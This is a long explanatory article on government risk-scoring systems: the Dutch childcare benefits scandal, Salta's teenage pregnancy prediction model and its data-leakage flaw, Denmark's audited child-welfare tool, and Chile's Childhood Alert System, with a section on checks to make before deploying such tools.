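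In one case, a fraud signal about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, according to Amnesty International. From July 2013 the office also had a standing request for a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to spot sudden increases. Nobody can now establish how often staff ran that query, because the employee responsible deleted the results, citing privacy law.

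None of this required the risk model, so replacing it with a fairer one would not have stopped the fraud team from continuing.

The tax authority recorded risk signals about people in a blacklist called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It switched the FSV off on 27 February 2020 after an investigation found that it broke privacy law in several ways. The 2024 inquiry concluded that agencies had made the harm worse by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores. The consultancy PwC had found in 2023 that sharing the model's scores with partner organisations did not directly lead anyone to cut or stop a benefit, but that does not rule out other consequences of being under suspicion.

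The benefits office also had its own, less well-known mark, "deviating treatment". An official could attach it to a person after a check, and every later application or change from that person went to manual review. Officials had no firm instructions on when to use it. One high score could therefore keep a family under scrutiny long after an official had dealt with the original application.

### What the inquiries found

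Warnings came before the political crisis. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the office had been disproportionately harsh toward 232 families. Around the same time, four public advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble.

The data protection authority received a tip about the use of dual nationality in April 2017. In response to its questions, the tax authority said that it held no dual nationality data on Dutch applicants and did not select people by nationality. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits office admitted that this reply was wrong or incomplete. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that the tax authority had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. As in Australia, officials delayed an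 outside body's work by not telling it the truth.

The regulator's July 2020 report covers only the processing of nationality data in childcare benefits, not the repayment rule or how much money each family lost. The regulator found three violations: keeping the second nationality of Dutch applicants, using citizenship in the model, and using nationality to search for organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory as well as unlawful. It issued a fine in December 2021.

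In July 2020, the same month as the regulator's report, the office's managers shut the model down for good because it did not comply with European data protection law. According to a letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette, they adopted the model's privacy impact assessment only in March 2021. That was eight months after the shutdown and about eight years after the model was first used, although such an assessment is meant to identify risks before people are exposed to them.

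A parliamentary committee spent the second half of 2020 questioning those involved and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December. *Unprecedented Injustice* examined the whole chain of policy, including the harsh treatment of small errors and the families' long struggle to find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 and then admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

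Amnesty International focused on the model in its October 2021 report. It drew on the regulator's findings, government documents and parliamentary debates, and concluded that the model's use of citizenship amounted to racial profiling. It also criticised the secrecy around the scores and the lack of any human rights assessment. Amnesty described the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

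The 2024 inquiry had the broader task of explaining how fraud policy across the benefits system had become so harsh. It held 40 public hearings and blamed all three branches of government. Parliament had passed bad laws and failed to repair them, and MPs and journalists had pushed for toughness. The inquiry found no statistically relevant risk indicators in the model and no correction for bias. Its members warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow". They recommended a bigger budget for the data protection authority, a right to personal contact with officials and, eventually, abolishing the benefits system.

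Both Amnesty and the inquiry also point to a financial incentive. The office had to show that its fraud work recovered enough money to cover its cost, which gave it a reason to keep finding fraud even where there was none. Robodebt's promised savings created similar pressure.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

The most detailed evidence comes from a study by the benefits office, which has an interest in the findings, though two outside professors reviewed the study's design and results. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 of them for rent benefit, from more than 80,000 people. By January 2024 the government had recognised around 5,500 of these people as victims of the childcare scandal. By the end of 2025 it had recognised a total of 43,753 victims, so the model had selected roughly one in eight of them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the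 count of 5,500 is older than the total. But the model did not necessarily cause the troubles of every victim it selected.

The office then compared 600 childcare applications that the model had selected with 600 that staff had checked only because the benefit was large. It included 100 known victims in each set. Of the other 500 in each set, the government had recognised 146 people as victims in the model's set and 145 in the comparison set. The numbers of blacklist entries were also similar, at 17 and 24 out of 600. How an application was selected seems to have made little difference to what happened once an official was handling it.

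"No harsher than other checks" is a low bar, however, when the other checks applied the same repayment rule. The study did not ask whether the model had been right to select anyone, or whether the officials' decisions were correct. There are signs that many were not. In the model's childcare set, 67 people objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. Officials had sent 448 letters asking for information and got no complete reply to 221, but sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases. In some procedures the office stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder, although the law required it to wait until the deadline had passed. (The study sampled by outcome, so these rates do not describe all selected families.)

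Officials cut or stopped 60% to 70% of selected benefits, but for the same reason, this does not show that the model was accurate. Some of those families had surely claimed too much, but others had failed to send a document, perhaps after only one letter asking for it.

Selection by the model did have some effects of its own. Officials gave the "deviating treatment" mark to 233 of the 600 applicants in the model's childcare set and to 186 in the comparison set. About 12% of all childcare applications that the model selected led to the label "intent or gross negligence", but the office has no comparable figure for other checks.

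The law, and the way officials and courts applied it, probably caused most of the financial ruin. Without the model, the office would still have checked applications, probably by selecting claims for large benefits, and the families it chose would have been subject to the same all-or-nothing rule. If that rule had not existed, a family flagged over a small mistake would usually have faced a delay and a modest correction. The fraud team's share is harder to estimate because there is no comparable count of the families it investigated.

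The model used citizenship as one factor in selecting applications for review, which helped determine who was exposed to that rule. This wronged even people whose benefits never changed, and comparing repayments will not measure that wrong. The case also casts doubt on human review as a safeguard, since a human decided every application the model selected.

### Compensation and delay

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for compensation. The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), lists 69,577 applicants and 43,753 recognised victims as of 31 December 2025. Of those victims, 43,301 had received at least the guaranteed minimum of €30,000. The average award was €40,418.

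The basic formula adds 25% of the amount at stake for material damage and €500 for every half-year that the problem lasted. If the problem lasted ten years for the family in the earlier example, these additions would be €2,500 and €10,000. With its original €10,000 returned, the family would get €22,500 in total, which is below the minimum, so the minimum would apply. About 61% of assessed victims received €30,000 or less.

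The programme has also made errors. Its quick first test missed about 14,740 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, a third of the total. By the end of 2025, parents and others had filed 19,903 objections, of which the programme had closed 11,200. It fully or partly upheld 37% of the objections on which it issued a formal decision.

The full assessments are almost complete, but compensation for additional damage, such as a lost home or job, is still slow. Parents who went through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, received €72,937 on average, while those who went to the official damages committee received about €26,000, according to figures that MPs cited in Officiële Bekendmakingen in February 2026. The two groups may have had different losses, but a gap that large gives parents good reason to wait for SGH.

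Many parents are still waiting. In September 2026 SGH was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to handle at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). Parents wait 180 days before SGH takes up a claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). In September the state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, told parliament that the target was under pressure and announced a task force. In October MPs complained that they saw no concrete action, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

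The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the government's reply to the Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). That is nearly €158,000 for each recognised parent, though the total also covers debt relief, help for children and the programme's staff.

In a case brought by the children of one victim, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. The ruling appeared on 25 November 2026, and van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised it with the state secretary eight days later in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If other courts follow it, the state could also owe damages to other victims' children, who probably outnumber the parents.

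## Could Salta's system predict teenage pregnancy?

Officials in Australia and the Netherlands could have checked a flagged claim against payslips or childcare bills. A prediction about a child's future is harder to check because the outcome hasn't happened yet. In 2018 the government of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, announced that it could name girls who would become pregnant five or six years later. Within weeks, computer scientists in Buenos Aires found a basic error in how the developers had tested the model.

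Teenage pregnancy was a real problem in Salta. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023) cites official statistics for 2017 in which mothers under 19 had 4,914 babies, more than 18% of births in the province. *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* (2026), a United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) study of early pregnancy in Salta, describes early motherhood there as something most of the girls did not choose or could not prevent.

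### What the province built and what it announced

Salta's Ministry of Early Childhood deployed the system, and Microsoft supplied the technology. In 2016 and 2017 the province and several charities surveyed just under 300,000 people in low-income neighbourhoods of the provincial capital, including 12,692 girls aged 10 to 19. El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas* quotes a Microsoft developer who gave a lower total of just over 200,000 residents. Wired's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022) reports that interviewers went to people's homes, asked questions, took photos and recorded GPS positions.

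Microsoft's announcement, quoted in TNI (2023), said that people would submit the data voluntarily. For girls under 18, the head of the household gave consent. But the director of an observatory on violence against women told Wired that families relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk. Many may therefore not have felt free to refuse.

The dataset recorded each girl's age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability and neighbourhood. It also recorded how many people lived in the home, whether the bathroom had hot water, whether the head of the household had dropped out of school, and whether the girl was or had been pregnant. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) reports that it contained nothing about contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence, and no data on boys or men. This list of variables may be incomplete, since Eticas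 Foundation's *Microsoft partners with Argentinian Province to predict teenage pregnancies and school drop-outs* mentions up to 80.

The developers used this data to train a boosted decision tree, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model gave each girl a risk score.

Salta's governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, presented the project at a Microsoft event on 20 March 2018 and said the province now had to go and find almost 500 girls. On 11 April he said on television that the technology could identify, by name and address, a girl who was "86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy".

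It is unclear whether the 86% was one girl's score or the accuracy of the whole model. The ministry's technology coordinator, Pablo Abeleira, claimed almost 90% precision in a pilot, and Wired cites a claim by the developers that 98.2% of predictions were correct. The Eticas Foundation reports a false positive rate of 15%. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag 1,500 girls in a group of 10,000 who would not become pregnant, three times the number on the governor's whole list. If the rate is right, the list must have come from a smaller group or a stricter cut-off.

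UNICEF helped develop the social indicators. The housing charity TECHO and the child malnutrition charity CONIN also took part. CONIN's founder, Abel Albino, campaigns against abortion, contraception and sex education in schools. Urtubey opposed legalising abortion, and his television appearance came in the week that Argentina's Congress began hearings on it. Peña and Varon (2019) argue that the promise to predict pregnancies gave opponents an excuse to call abortion laws unnecessary. This account of the politics is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that the politics shaped the model.

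The ministry never explained what it would do for a girl on the list. Pedace and colleagues report that the official in charge mentioned "family strengthening" and a "human approach". When a journalist asked whether the programme included sex education and condoms, the official replied only that the team passed the results to the relevant departments. Until 2018, Salta did not provide the comprehensive sex education that a national law had required since 2007. The province could have provided it to every pupil without a prediction system.

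It is also unknown whether officials ever acted on a score. There is good evidence for the survey and for a working database of case files. The Microsoft developer Facundo Davancens also posted a technical description of the model on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in November 2017. Hagerty and colleagues quote a journalist who watched an official open the file of a 16-year-old, which covered her medical treatment, schooling and living conditions. She was already pregnant, so the file showed how closely the ministry could monitor a family but was not evidence that it could predict anything.

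Peña and Varon wrote in 2019 that Salta was still using the platform and that it had spread to three other Argentine provinces and to Colombia. The Eticas Foundation describes those governments as still negotiating. The accounts may differ partly because "platform" covered both the survey software and the pregnancy model. FIRN's *Not My AI* (2022), also by Varon and Peña, cites a government announcement from May 2016 that Tierra del Fuego was using Salta's platform. That was 18 months before Davancens described the model, so Tierra del Fuego had presumably adopted only the survey software. Salta's government changed in 2019, and its officials stopped talking about the project. Three years later, Wired could not establish whether it had ended.

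### Why the reported accuracy was too high

Researchers at LIAA, the University of Buenos Aires's applied artificial intelligence laboratory, studied Davancens's description and published their criticism in 2018. LIAA's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) sets out three problems.

The first is data leakage, in which information about the answer reaches the model during training or testing and makes its measured accuracy too high. Developers normally train a model on some records and test it on others it has not seen. Pregnant girls were a small minority in Salta's data, and a model can score well on such data by ignoring the minority. Davancens therefore used SMOTE, a common technique that adds synthetic records by slightly varying real ones, but applied it before separating the training records from the test records. Near-copies of the same girl's record could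 then end up in both sets.

Suppose a survey has 1,000 records, of which 100 are positive, meaning that the girl is or has been pregnant. The developer adds nine near-copies of each positive record, which makes 1,000 positive and 900 negative records. A random 80/20 split puts about 380 records in the test set, and about 200 of them are positive. Each of those 200 has nine near-copies, and each near-copy has a one in five chance of being in the test set. The chance that all nine are there, leaving none in the training set, is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost every positive record in the test set therefore has a near-copy in the training set.

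Suppose a model only memorises, flagging a record only if it closely matches a positive record from training. In this test it flags all 200 positive records and none of the 180 negative ones, as long as no other girl has nearly the same details. Its measured accuracy is 100%. But if the ministry runs it on 1,000 new girls, 100 of whom will become pregnant, it flags none of those 100.

The developer could have avoided this by splitting the records first and copying only those in the training set. The test set would then contain 200 real records, 20 of them positive, with no copies in the training set. The memorising model would miss all 20. Its accuracy would still be 90%, because it would be right about the other 180, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a model meant to detect something rare.

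Salta's model may not have been this bad, and it may have learned something useful, but LIAA concluded that nobody can know its true accuracy from this test. Luciana Ferrer, one of the critics, told El Cronista that if Davancens's description was accurate, the error was not a matter of opinion, but that a careful team could do better. Another reader had reported nearly the same fault on the GitHub page.

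LIAA's second objection concerns the survey answers. Abortion was illegal in most circumstances until December 2020, and many families hide a teenager's pregnancy. Ferrer pointed out that many girls would not feel safe telling an interviewer the truth, and that some better-off girls had access to safe abortions. The survey covered only poor neighbourhoods, so the model could not compare rich with poor, but girls in those neighbourhoods may also have differed in how willing they were to report a pregnancy. If one girl in ten has been pregnant in each of two neighbourhoods, but 90% of those girls report it in one and 50% in the other, the survey records rates of 9% and 5%, and the model learns a false difference between the neighbourhoods.

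Even with honest answers and a proper test, the data could not be used to answer the governor's question, because the survey recorded a girl's circumstances at the same time as it asked whether she was or had been pregnant. Predicting a pregnancy five or six years ahead requires data on girls' lives from five or six years before it. At best, LIAA says, Salta's model could identify girls who were already pregnant or had been.

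The two tasks can have quite different answers. A 19-year-old has had many more years to become pregnant than an 11-year-old, so a model trained on this survey would tend to treat older age as a risk, which doesn't help anyone choose which 11-year-olds need support. A baby also adds a person to the household, so a larger household could be a result of pregnancy instead of a warning sign. And because the data came from 2016 and 2017, nobody could have tested a five-year prediction before 2021. There is therefore no evidence that the system could do what the governor claimed.

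Neither Microsoft nor the ministry appears to have answered these technical criticisms. When campaigners objected that the data was on servers outside Argentina, officials replied that this was legal. The World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit that interviewed ministry staff in 2018, urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's effects and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy. The ministry did none of this, according to Hagerty and colleagues.

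Despite the criticism, Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship signed an agreement with Microsoft in September 2019 for a six-month trial of a similar tool. The agreement cited Salta as useful experience. Researchers working on FIRN's study asked Microsoft for the results, and the company cancelled an interview it had scheduled. The ministry told them it had no information about the margin of error and was not using the technology.

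### What an honest accuracy figure would mean

Even without the leakage, the list could have been mostly wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 girls will become pregnant, and a proper test shows that the model is right for 80% of the girls who will and 80% of those who won't. It correctly flags 80 of the 100, but it also flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 girls. A governor could truthfully call this model 80% accurate, even though 180 of the 260 girls on its list, or 69%, are false positives.

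If the model's accuracy rises to the governor's 86% for both groups, it flags 86 girls correctly and 126 wrongly, so 59% of its flags are still wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 girls will become pregnant, the same model flags 43 correctly and 133 wrongly, and the share of wrong flags rises to 76%.

Such a list still has some value. In the first example, a flagged girl is about three times as likely to become pregnant as the average girl. If a flag leads to an offer of free contraceptive advice, 180 unnecessary offers do little harm. A visit from officials to discuss a daughter's predicted pregnancy could do more harm, because it could stigmatise the girl. For the youngest girls in the survey, who were ten, a pregnancy would be the result of sexual violence, possibly by someone in the home. Salta never said what a flag would lead to, so nobody could judge whether the system's errors were acceptable.

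### What auditors found in Denmark

Salta's critics had only a developer's description to work from, but independent researchers in Denmark obtained the formula for a tool called Decision Support. Danish municipalities received 138,088 notifications of concern about children in 2019, and social workers have to make a first assessment of each within 24 hours. A research team inspired by Allegheny County's tool developed Decision Support, which gives each reported child a risk score from 1 to 10. Social workers in two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, tried it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

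Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited this version in *Failing Our Youngest*. They obtained the model's structure, its weights and some details of its training through a freedom of information request. Privacy rules prevented them from getting the training data, and the developers declined to share the code or the evaluation results. The auditors therefore could not measure how often the tool was right, but they could check its method and use the formula to score fictional children.

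The developers had trained the tool on about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days, the child was placed outside the home, was the subject of a severe notification, or received a "preventive measure" under the Social Services Act. Severe notifications concerned physical or sexual abuse, a crime by the child, or a parent's substance abuse. Preventive measures range from foster care to practical help and a place in a youth club, and it is unclear from the documentation which ones counted. A child whose family accepted practical help may therefore have been counted as maltreated, while a richer family could buy the same help privately and leave no record.

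Social workers themselves decide on placements and preventive measures. If a high score persuades a social worker to place a child in care, the placement later counts as evidence that the score was right.

The three kinds of severe notification were also inputs to the model, which Hansen and colleagues criticise as self-fulfilling. Past reports can legitimately help predict new ones, so this is less clearly an error. But it means the tool partly predicts who will be reported again, an outcome Allegheny County dropped from its own tool.

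The auditors also found data leakage. The developers had rescaled each variable using its average and spread across all the records before they set the test records aside, so information about the test records influenced the training. With so many records, this probably inflated the results much less than Salta's copies did, but nobody outside the team can check without the evaluation. For an earlier version, the developers reported an AUC of about 0.75. Given one random child who met their definition of maltreatment and one who did not, the model would rank the first higher about three times in four. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

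The clearest fault was the effect of age. The formula adds nine weighted features, and age has the largest weight. By the audit's weights, being 17 instead of newborn adds about 0.19 to the raw score, roughly as much as a recent report of physical or sexual abuse. A fictional 17-year-old with no recorded problems scored 8 out of 10. A 12-year-old with one notification, such as a report of often skipping school, scored 7, and a newborn whose parents were reported for substance abuse scored 6.

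The same thing happened with real children in the pilot. The tool gave a score of 1 to a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect. The social worker had rated the child's risk at 9 and kept that rating. In another case, the tool gave a 10 to a 16-year-old reported for a crime, and the social worker raised an initial rating of 4 to 8.

Age probably got so much weight because Danish authorities receive more notifications about older children and place more of them outside the home. Small children often cannot tell anyone what is happening to them. The tool may therefore have predicted its proxies fairly well and still misranked children by how much danger they were in.

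The formula treated foster placements inconsistently. A placement in the past year lowered the score, while one in the past five years raised it. The reduction was too small to matter much, but it should have prompted someone to question the formula. The 1 to 10 scale was also easy to misread. The developers set the cut-offs so that a tenth of the scores fell in each band, so a 10 meant that a child's score was in the top tenth, not that maltreatment was nearly certain.

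The developers have since built a more complex version with a reported AUC of 0.84. They say it is unbiased by gender and ethnicity, but the auditors saw no evidence for this. Independent legal experts doubted that testing it on real cases was lawful, and further pilots were on hold when Hansen and colleagues published their audit.

### Checks before any use

An agency should first write down what it wants to predict, over what period, and how it will help the people it flags. If it cannot name a useful action, it has no reason to build the model. It should also ask whether it could offer the same help to everyone, or to a whole neighbourhood, without scoring individuals.

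Next, it should check whether the data can answer its question. The features must predate the outcome by at least as long as the system is meant to predict ahead. To test a proxy, the agency can have experienced caseworkers read a sample of full case files, without seeing the scores, and judge which children were really in danger. If their judgements differ greatly from the recorded outcomes, a better algorithm will not help.

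To test accuracy, the developers should set aside the test records before copying or rescaling any data. They should keep members of the same household together in either the training set or the test set, because siblings share many details. A second test on a later year or another town would show whether the model works outside the data used to build it.

The agency should then compare the model with a simple rule and with what its staff already do. The model will probably do only slightly better, if at all. Hansen and colleagues cite a study in which 160 research teams used detailed data on thousands of families to predict how children's lives would turn out. The best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark.

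Results should state how many people the model would flag at the planned cut-off, how many of those flags would be wrong and how many cases it would miss. The agency needs the same counts by age, sex, ethnicity and income. The outcome has to be as common in the test set as it is in real life. Caseworkers should also try the model on fictional cases. Any caseworker could have seen that a newborn with addicted parents should not score below a teenager with no recorded problems.

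If the model passes, the agency can run it silently for a while. The software scores new cases, staff handle them as usual without seeing the scores, and the agency later compares the scores with the outcomes. This prevents the scores from influencing the outcomes used to judge them. Such a trial is slow, and Salta's would have taken five or six years, but a shorter one could not have tested the claim.

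Hansen and colleagues recommend audits during development and say that one team should not build, test and introduce a high-risk system alone. The agency's contract should therefore give independent auditors access to the code, the evaluation and, under privacy safeguards, the data. Denmark's auditors had to request this access and could be refused. The agency should also decide in advance which results would end the project, because that decision is much harder after a governor has announced the project's success on television.

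## What happened when Chile scored children for risk?

The team that built Chile's Childhood Alert System (Sistema Alerta Niñez) took more care than Salta's developers. It studied seven foreign tools, including Salta's, compared the model's performance for rich and poor children, described its method in a long final report and warned the government about some of the weaknesses. Many of the problems came later, when a ministry had to run the model and account for it.

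More than a thousand children died in Chile's privatised care homes between 2005 and 2016, according to *Risk Scoring Children in Chile*, an article from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ) at New York University. The deaths made child protection a major political issue. Sebastián Piñera proposed an early warning system in his 2017 presidential programme and announced it again on his first day in office, 11 March 2018. He wanted the state to find children who were leaving school, taking drugs or committing a first offence before they ended up in a home.

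### A tender with one bidder

Valderrama (2021), in *The Child Alert System*, uses tender documents and transparency requests to reconstruct what followed, because key officials refused interviews. Two branches of the Ministry of Social Development and Family shared the project. The Undersecretariat for Social Assessment bought the model in 2018, before Chile had settled the role of the local children's offices that would use it. The Undersecretariat for Children set up those offices in 2019.

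In May 2018 GobLab, a research group at Adolfo Ibáñez University, invited Rhema Vaithianathan to Chile to meet ministry staff. Vaithianathan co-directs the Centre for Social Data Analytics (CSDA) at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand and led the development of Allegheny County's tool. The ministry published its tender on 6 September. One week later GobLab held a seminar with Vaithianathan, and the head of the undersecretariat that was buying the model gave a welcoming speech. The two universities were the only bidder and won the contract in October.

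Valderrama thinks the tender looks tailored to this team. The suspicion is fair, but few teams anywhere had built such a model, so a tender that gave 60% of the points for experience would have favoured this one anyway. The ministry gave another 20% for the proposed method and none for data ethics or transparency. Instead, it asked the winner to identify the ethical issues.

CSDA's *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)* describes a three-month contract, beginning in November 2018, to explore whether a predictive risk tool was feasible. The contract cost 159 million pesos, then about US$231,000, and the work continued until June 2019. By then the pilot had begun, with an agreement in March for an office in La Florida, and it grew to 12 municipalities.

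### What the model predicted

The developers used records, with names removed, of about 3.9 million children who were under 16 on 30 June 2016, and gave the model 280 features of each child. Of these, 75 described the family's past use of programmes run by SENAME, the national agency then responsible for child protection and youth justice. Another 57 came from school records, 39 from Chile Crece Contigo, a public programme for pregnancy and early childhood, 32 from the register that ranks households for benefits, and 16 from the civil registry. The remaining 61 described conditions near the child's home, such as burglaries and unemployment.

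The ministry hoped to prevent many harms, including abuse, school dropout, drug use, teenage pregnancy and child labour. No database recorded all of these, so the developers used contact with SENAME over the next two years as a proxy. They tried several versions, and the model was best at predicting "separation", meaning a court had ordered the child into foster or residential care. Their main definition also counted teenagers in youth detention, so a high score could mean that a child was a likely victim or a likely offender.

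The developers chose LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features to zero. It was easier to interpret than the more complex methods they tried and about as accurate. They tested it on a third of the records, which they had held out from training. Flagging the 5% of children with the highest scores caught 77.5% of the 14- and 15-year-olds whom the state later separated from their families, and 68.5% of those aged three or under. It caught far fewer of the children who later died from any cause, 25.2% and 11.6% in the same age groups.

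These results look good, but the final report gave no false positive rate. One in twenty children in the data is about 196,000, and Valderrama expects many of the flagged children to need no services.

The model probably also did worse in practice than in the test. Officials could have changed some of the records after the 2016 cut-off, which would have leaked later information into the features. The developers told the ministry to look for this once the system was running on live data. A bigger problem is that the test included children who were already in SENAME's network or before the courts, and the local offices did not take these children. A history with SENAME was among the best predictors. Without the SENAME features, the model caught 40.1% of later separations among the youngest children, instead of 68.5%. Nobody appears to have published a test on only the children whom the offices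 could help.

### Why poor families are easier to see

Suppose two mothers have severe depression. One goes to a public clinic, where a nurse enters it as a risk in Chile Crece Contigo. The other pays a private psychiatrist, and no government database records it. The developers replaced every missing value with zero, which also meant "no problem", so the second mother's child looks safer. They added columns that marked when a child was absent from a source, but richer families are more likely to be absent, so the model could learn to give absent children low scores.

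The outcome is biased in the same way. Poor families often see nurses, social workers and benefit officials, who can notice and report trouble. Richer families meet fewer of these professionals and can pay for therapy or childcare before a court gets involved. A rich child in danger is therefore less likely than a poor child in danger to appear in the SENAME records used to train the model.

Some of the difference in risk is surely real. Poverty puts parents under strain, and the developers found more deaths as well as more separations among the poorest children. The state records a death whatever the family earns, but many of these deaths must have been from illness or accidents, so they are weak evidence of abuse. CHRGJ also goes too far in writing that the tool "completely ignores wealthier groups". The data included private schools, though the tool had less information about their pupils.

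The developers found that the model caught a larger share of later separations among poorer children than among richer ones. They could only measure the gap roughly, because half of the children aged three or under had no socioeconomic classification. Removing the SENAME features did not solve the problem and mostly made the predictions worse, so the developers advised the ministry to train frontline staff to remember that the model was less sensitive to danger in richer homes. This advice is hard to follow because case managers who work from a list do not see the children missing from it.

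The final report did not examine differences by sex or region. On ethnicity, the developers wrote that in Chile "we frankly don't see similar concerns about race" to those in the United States. CHRGJ objects that indigenous Chileans have the country's highest poverty rates, so a model that gives higher scores to poor families will probably flag more of their children. The developers should at least have checked whether it did.

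### From the list to the front door

The undersecretariat sent each local office a list of children ranked by score. The office's coordinator assigned the families at the top to case managers, who each handled at least 40 cases at a time. A case manager had ten working days to make three attempts to reach a family and invite it to take part. If the family refused or the manager could not find it, the coordinator moved on to the next family on the list.

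Families that accepted got a home visit, an interview and an assessment on a standard scale of family functioning. The case manager then drew up a plan lasting up to four months, which could include benefits, health services or school services. After the plan ended, the case manager followed the family for up to six months. By the end of January 2020, the 12 offices had worked with 1,529 families and provided family therapy to 314 of them.

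The ministry's documents for the offices came to describe the system as a "support" or "supplement" to what local staff knew. Valderrama sums up its role as "just another input". The score appeared in one column of the list, beside alerts from Chile Crece Contigo and from local professionals such as teachers and health workers, and coordinators did not have to follow the list's order. But the model was still the main way into the programme. In November 2020, it had identified 56.8% of the children the offices were helping, compared with 32% for Chile Crece Contigo and 11.2% for the local professionals.

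Finding a child early also helps only if services are available, however good the ranking is. The pilot offices could provide their own therapy and case management, but they depended on local services for most other help. Children who needed specialised protection could face a long wait. In 2023, 44.8% of court-ordered protection measures were on a waiting list, according to *Balance inicial a la implementación de las Oficinas Locales de la Niñez* (2025), a review by Chile's children's ombudsman, the Defensoría de la Niñez.

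Most families probably did not know that a model had scored their child. The score came before the case manager's visit, and the family had not necessarily asked for help. During the visit, the case manager could ask a parent to sign a consent form that let the ministry use any data "necessary for the targeting of services". The form did not mention a prediction or a risk score. A family could turn down the help, but by then the ministry had already used the family's data.

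The developers had recommended clear consent and a way for families to opt out. They also wrote that separate consent mattered less in Chile, because people had for decades let the state use their data to rank them for benefits. That comparison is weak because a family that joins the benefits register knows it is applying for something, while the alert system could also include families that had never joined. Agreeing to be ranked by income also doesn't imply consent to a prediction that a court will take your child away.

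### Who could check the model?

The ministry received a detailed final report, a list of all the features and a three-day workshop in July 2019. But the developers had left several decisions to the ministry, including whether to use the SENAME features and whether to flag the top 5% or the top 10%. Valderrama could not find out what the ministry decided or confirm which outcome the live model predicted. Officials said only that the method was largely unchanged.

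After the handover, the ministry depended on outside firms to keep the system running. One of them, Actis, received five purchase orders between October 2018 and July 2020. In one resolution, the ministry justified hiring Actis on the ground that it knew the system's design best, which is how an agency becomes tied to a supplier. A different firm took over in September 2020. Together the orders came to about 210 million pesos, more than the model itself had cost. The procurement documents specify a project manager and two web programmers, but nobody to check whether the predictions were still accurate. Officials told Valderrama that improving the model was not a priority, for budget reasons.

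The World Bank studied how the government had set up the pilot's offices, and the United Nations Development Programme planned to measure how the offices' work, especially the therapy, affected families. Neither study would show whether the model picked the right children. Officials said that a Spanish firm, Eticas Consulting, had been hired to audit the ranking for bias, with money from the Inter-American Development Bank. By March 2021 there was no public information on the audit's criteria or results.

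The ministry itself seems to have known little about how the scores changed over time. When Valderrama asked what share of children's scores had gone up or down in six months, it replied that it had no such percentages. It refused to give a breakdown of the flagged children by sex, age or income, arguing that this might identify them. Officials also cited the system's pilot status as a reason not to say more. But outsiders most need the results during a pilot, when the model is still easy to change or drop.

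The law gave families little protection. Chile had a data protection act from 1999 but, as Valderrama notes, no data protection authority, and the government did not assess the system's effect on human rights. Article 20 of the act lets public bodies process personal data without consent for matters within their remit, so the ministry may have asked parents for consent it believed it did not need. New requirements take effect in December 2026, and Achá Álvarez, in *Los desafíos para instituciones públicas con la entrada en vigor*, expects them to be a significant challenge for public bodies. Achá Álvarez heads the ministry's social information division and sat on the committee that evaluated the 2018 bid.

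Children and parents had no say in the design. The developers held only five interviews with Chilean experts, chosen from a list the ministry had approved, and spoke to three people from abroad, two of whom worked at the developers' own centre. They admitted the sample was small and recommended a wider consultation once the ministry had designed the pilot. Valderrama found no sign that this consultation took place.

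### Did it help or harm children?

The government argued that the state usually intervenes too late. By the time a court removes a child, the child has already been harmed, and the remaining options are expensive and often bad. A model can search millions of records and find a family that nobody has reported and that would not know where to ask for help. The developers called it "an imperative that is both economic and ethical" to put the families at highest risk first when services are scarce. They also argued that unequal error rates matter less when a high score leads to an offer of help rather than punishment.

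Critics reply that an unexpected visit from an official can feel like an accusation and could start a conflict at home. They also worry about a feedback loop, because more visits to poor neighbourhoods would produce more alerts there. By 2021 the local alerts had not caused such a loop, since the ministry did not feed them into the model. CHRGJ points out that governments elsewhere had rejected similar tools. New Zealand's social development minister stopped an earlier tool from the same research group, and Illinois dropped a different one that had rated hundreds of children as certain to be hurt while failing to flag some who died.

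The argument about voluntary help seems right but incomplete, because a parent who learns that the state considers their child at risk may not feel free to refuse.

There is no documented case of the Chilean model harming a child or family, but this is limited reassurance because the ministry would not say whether it had recorded any. There is also no good evidence that the model helped anyone. Some families surely gained from therapy or a benefit they had been missing, but a nurse might have found and referred them just as well without the model.

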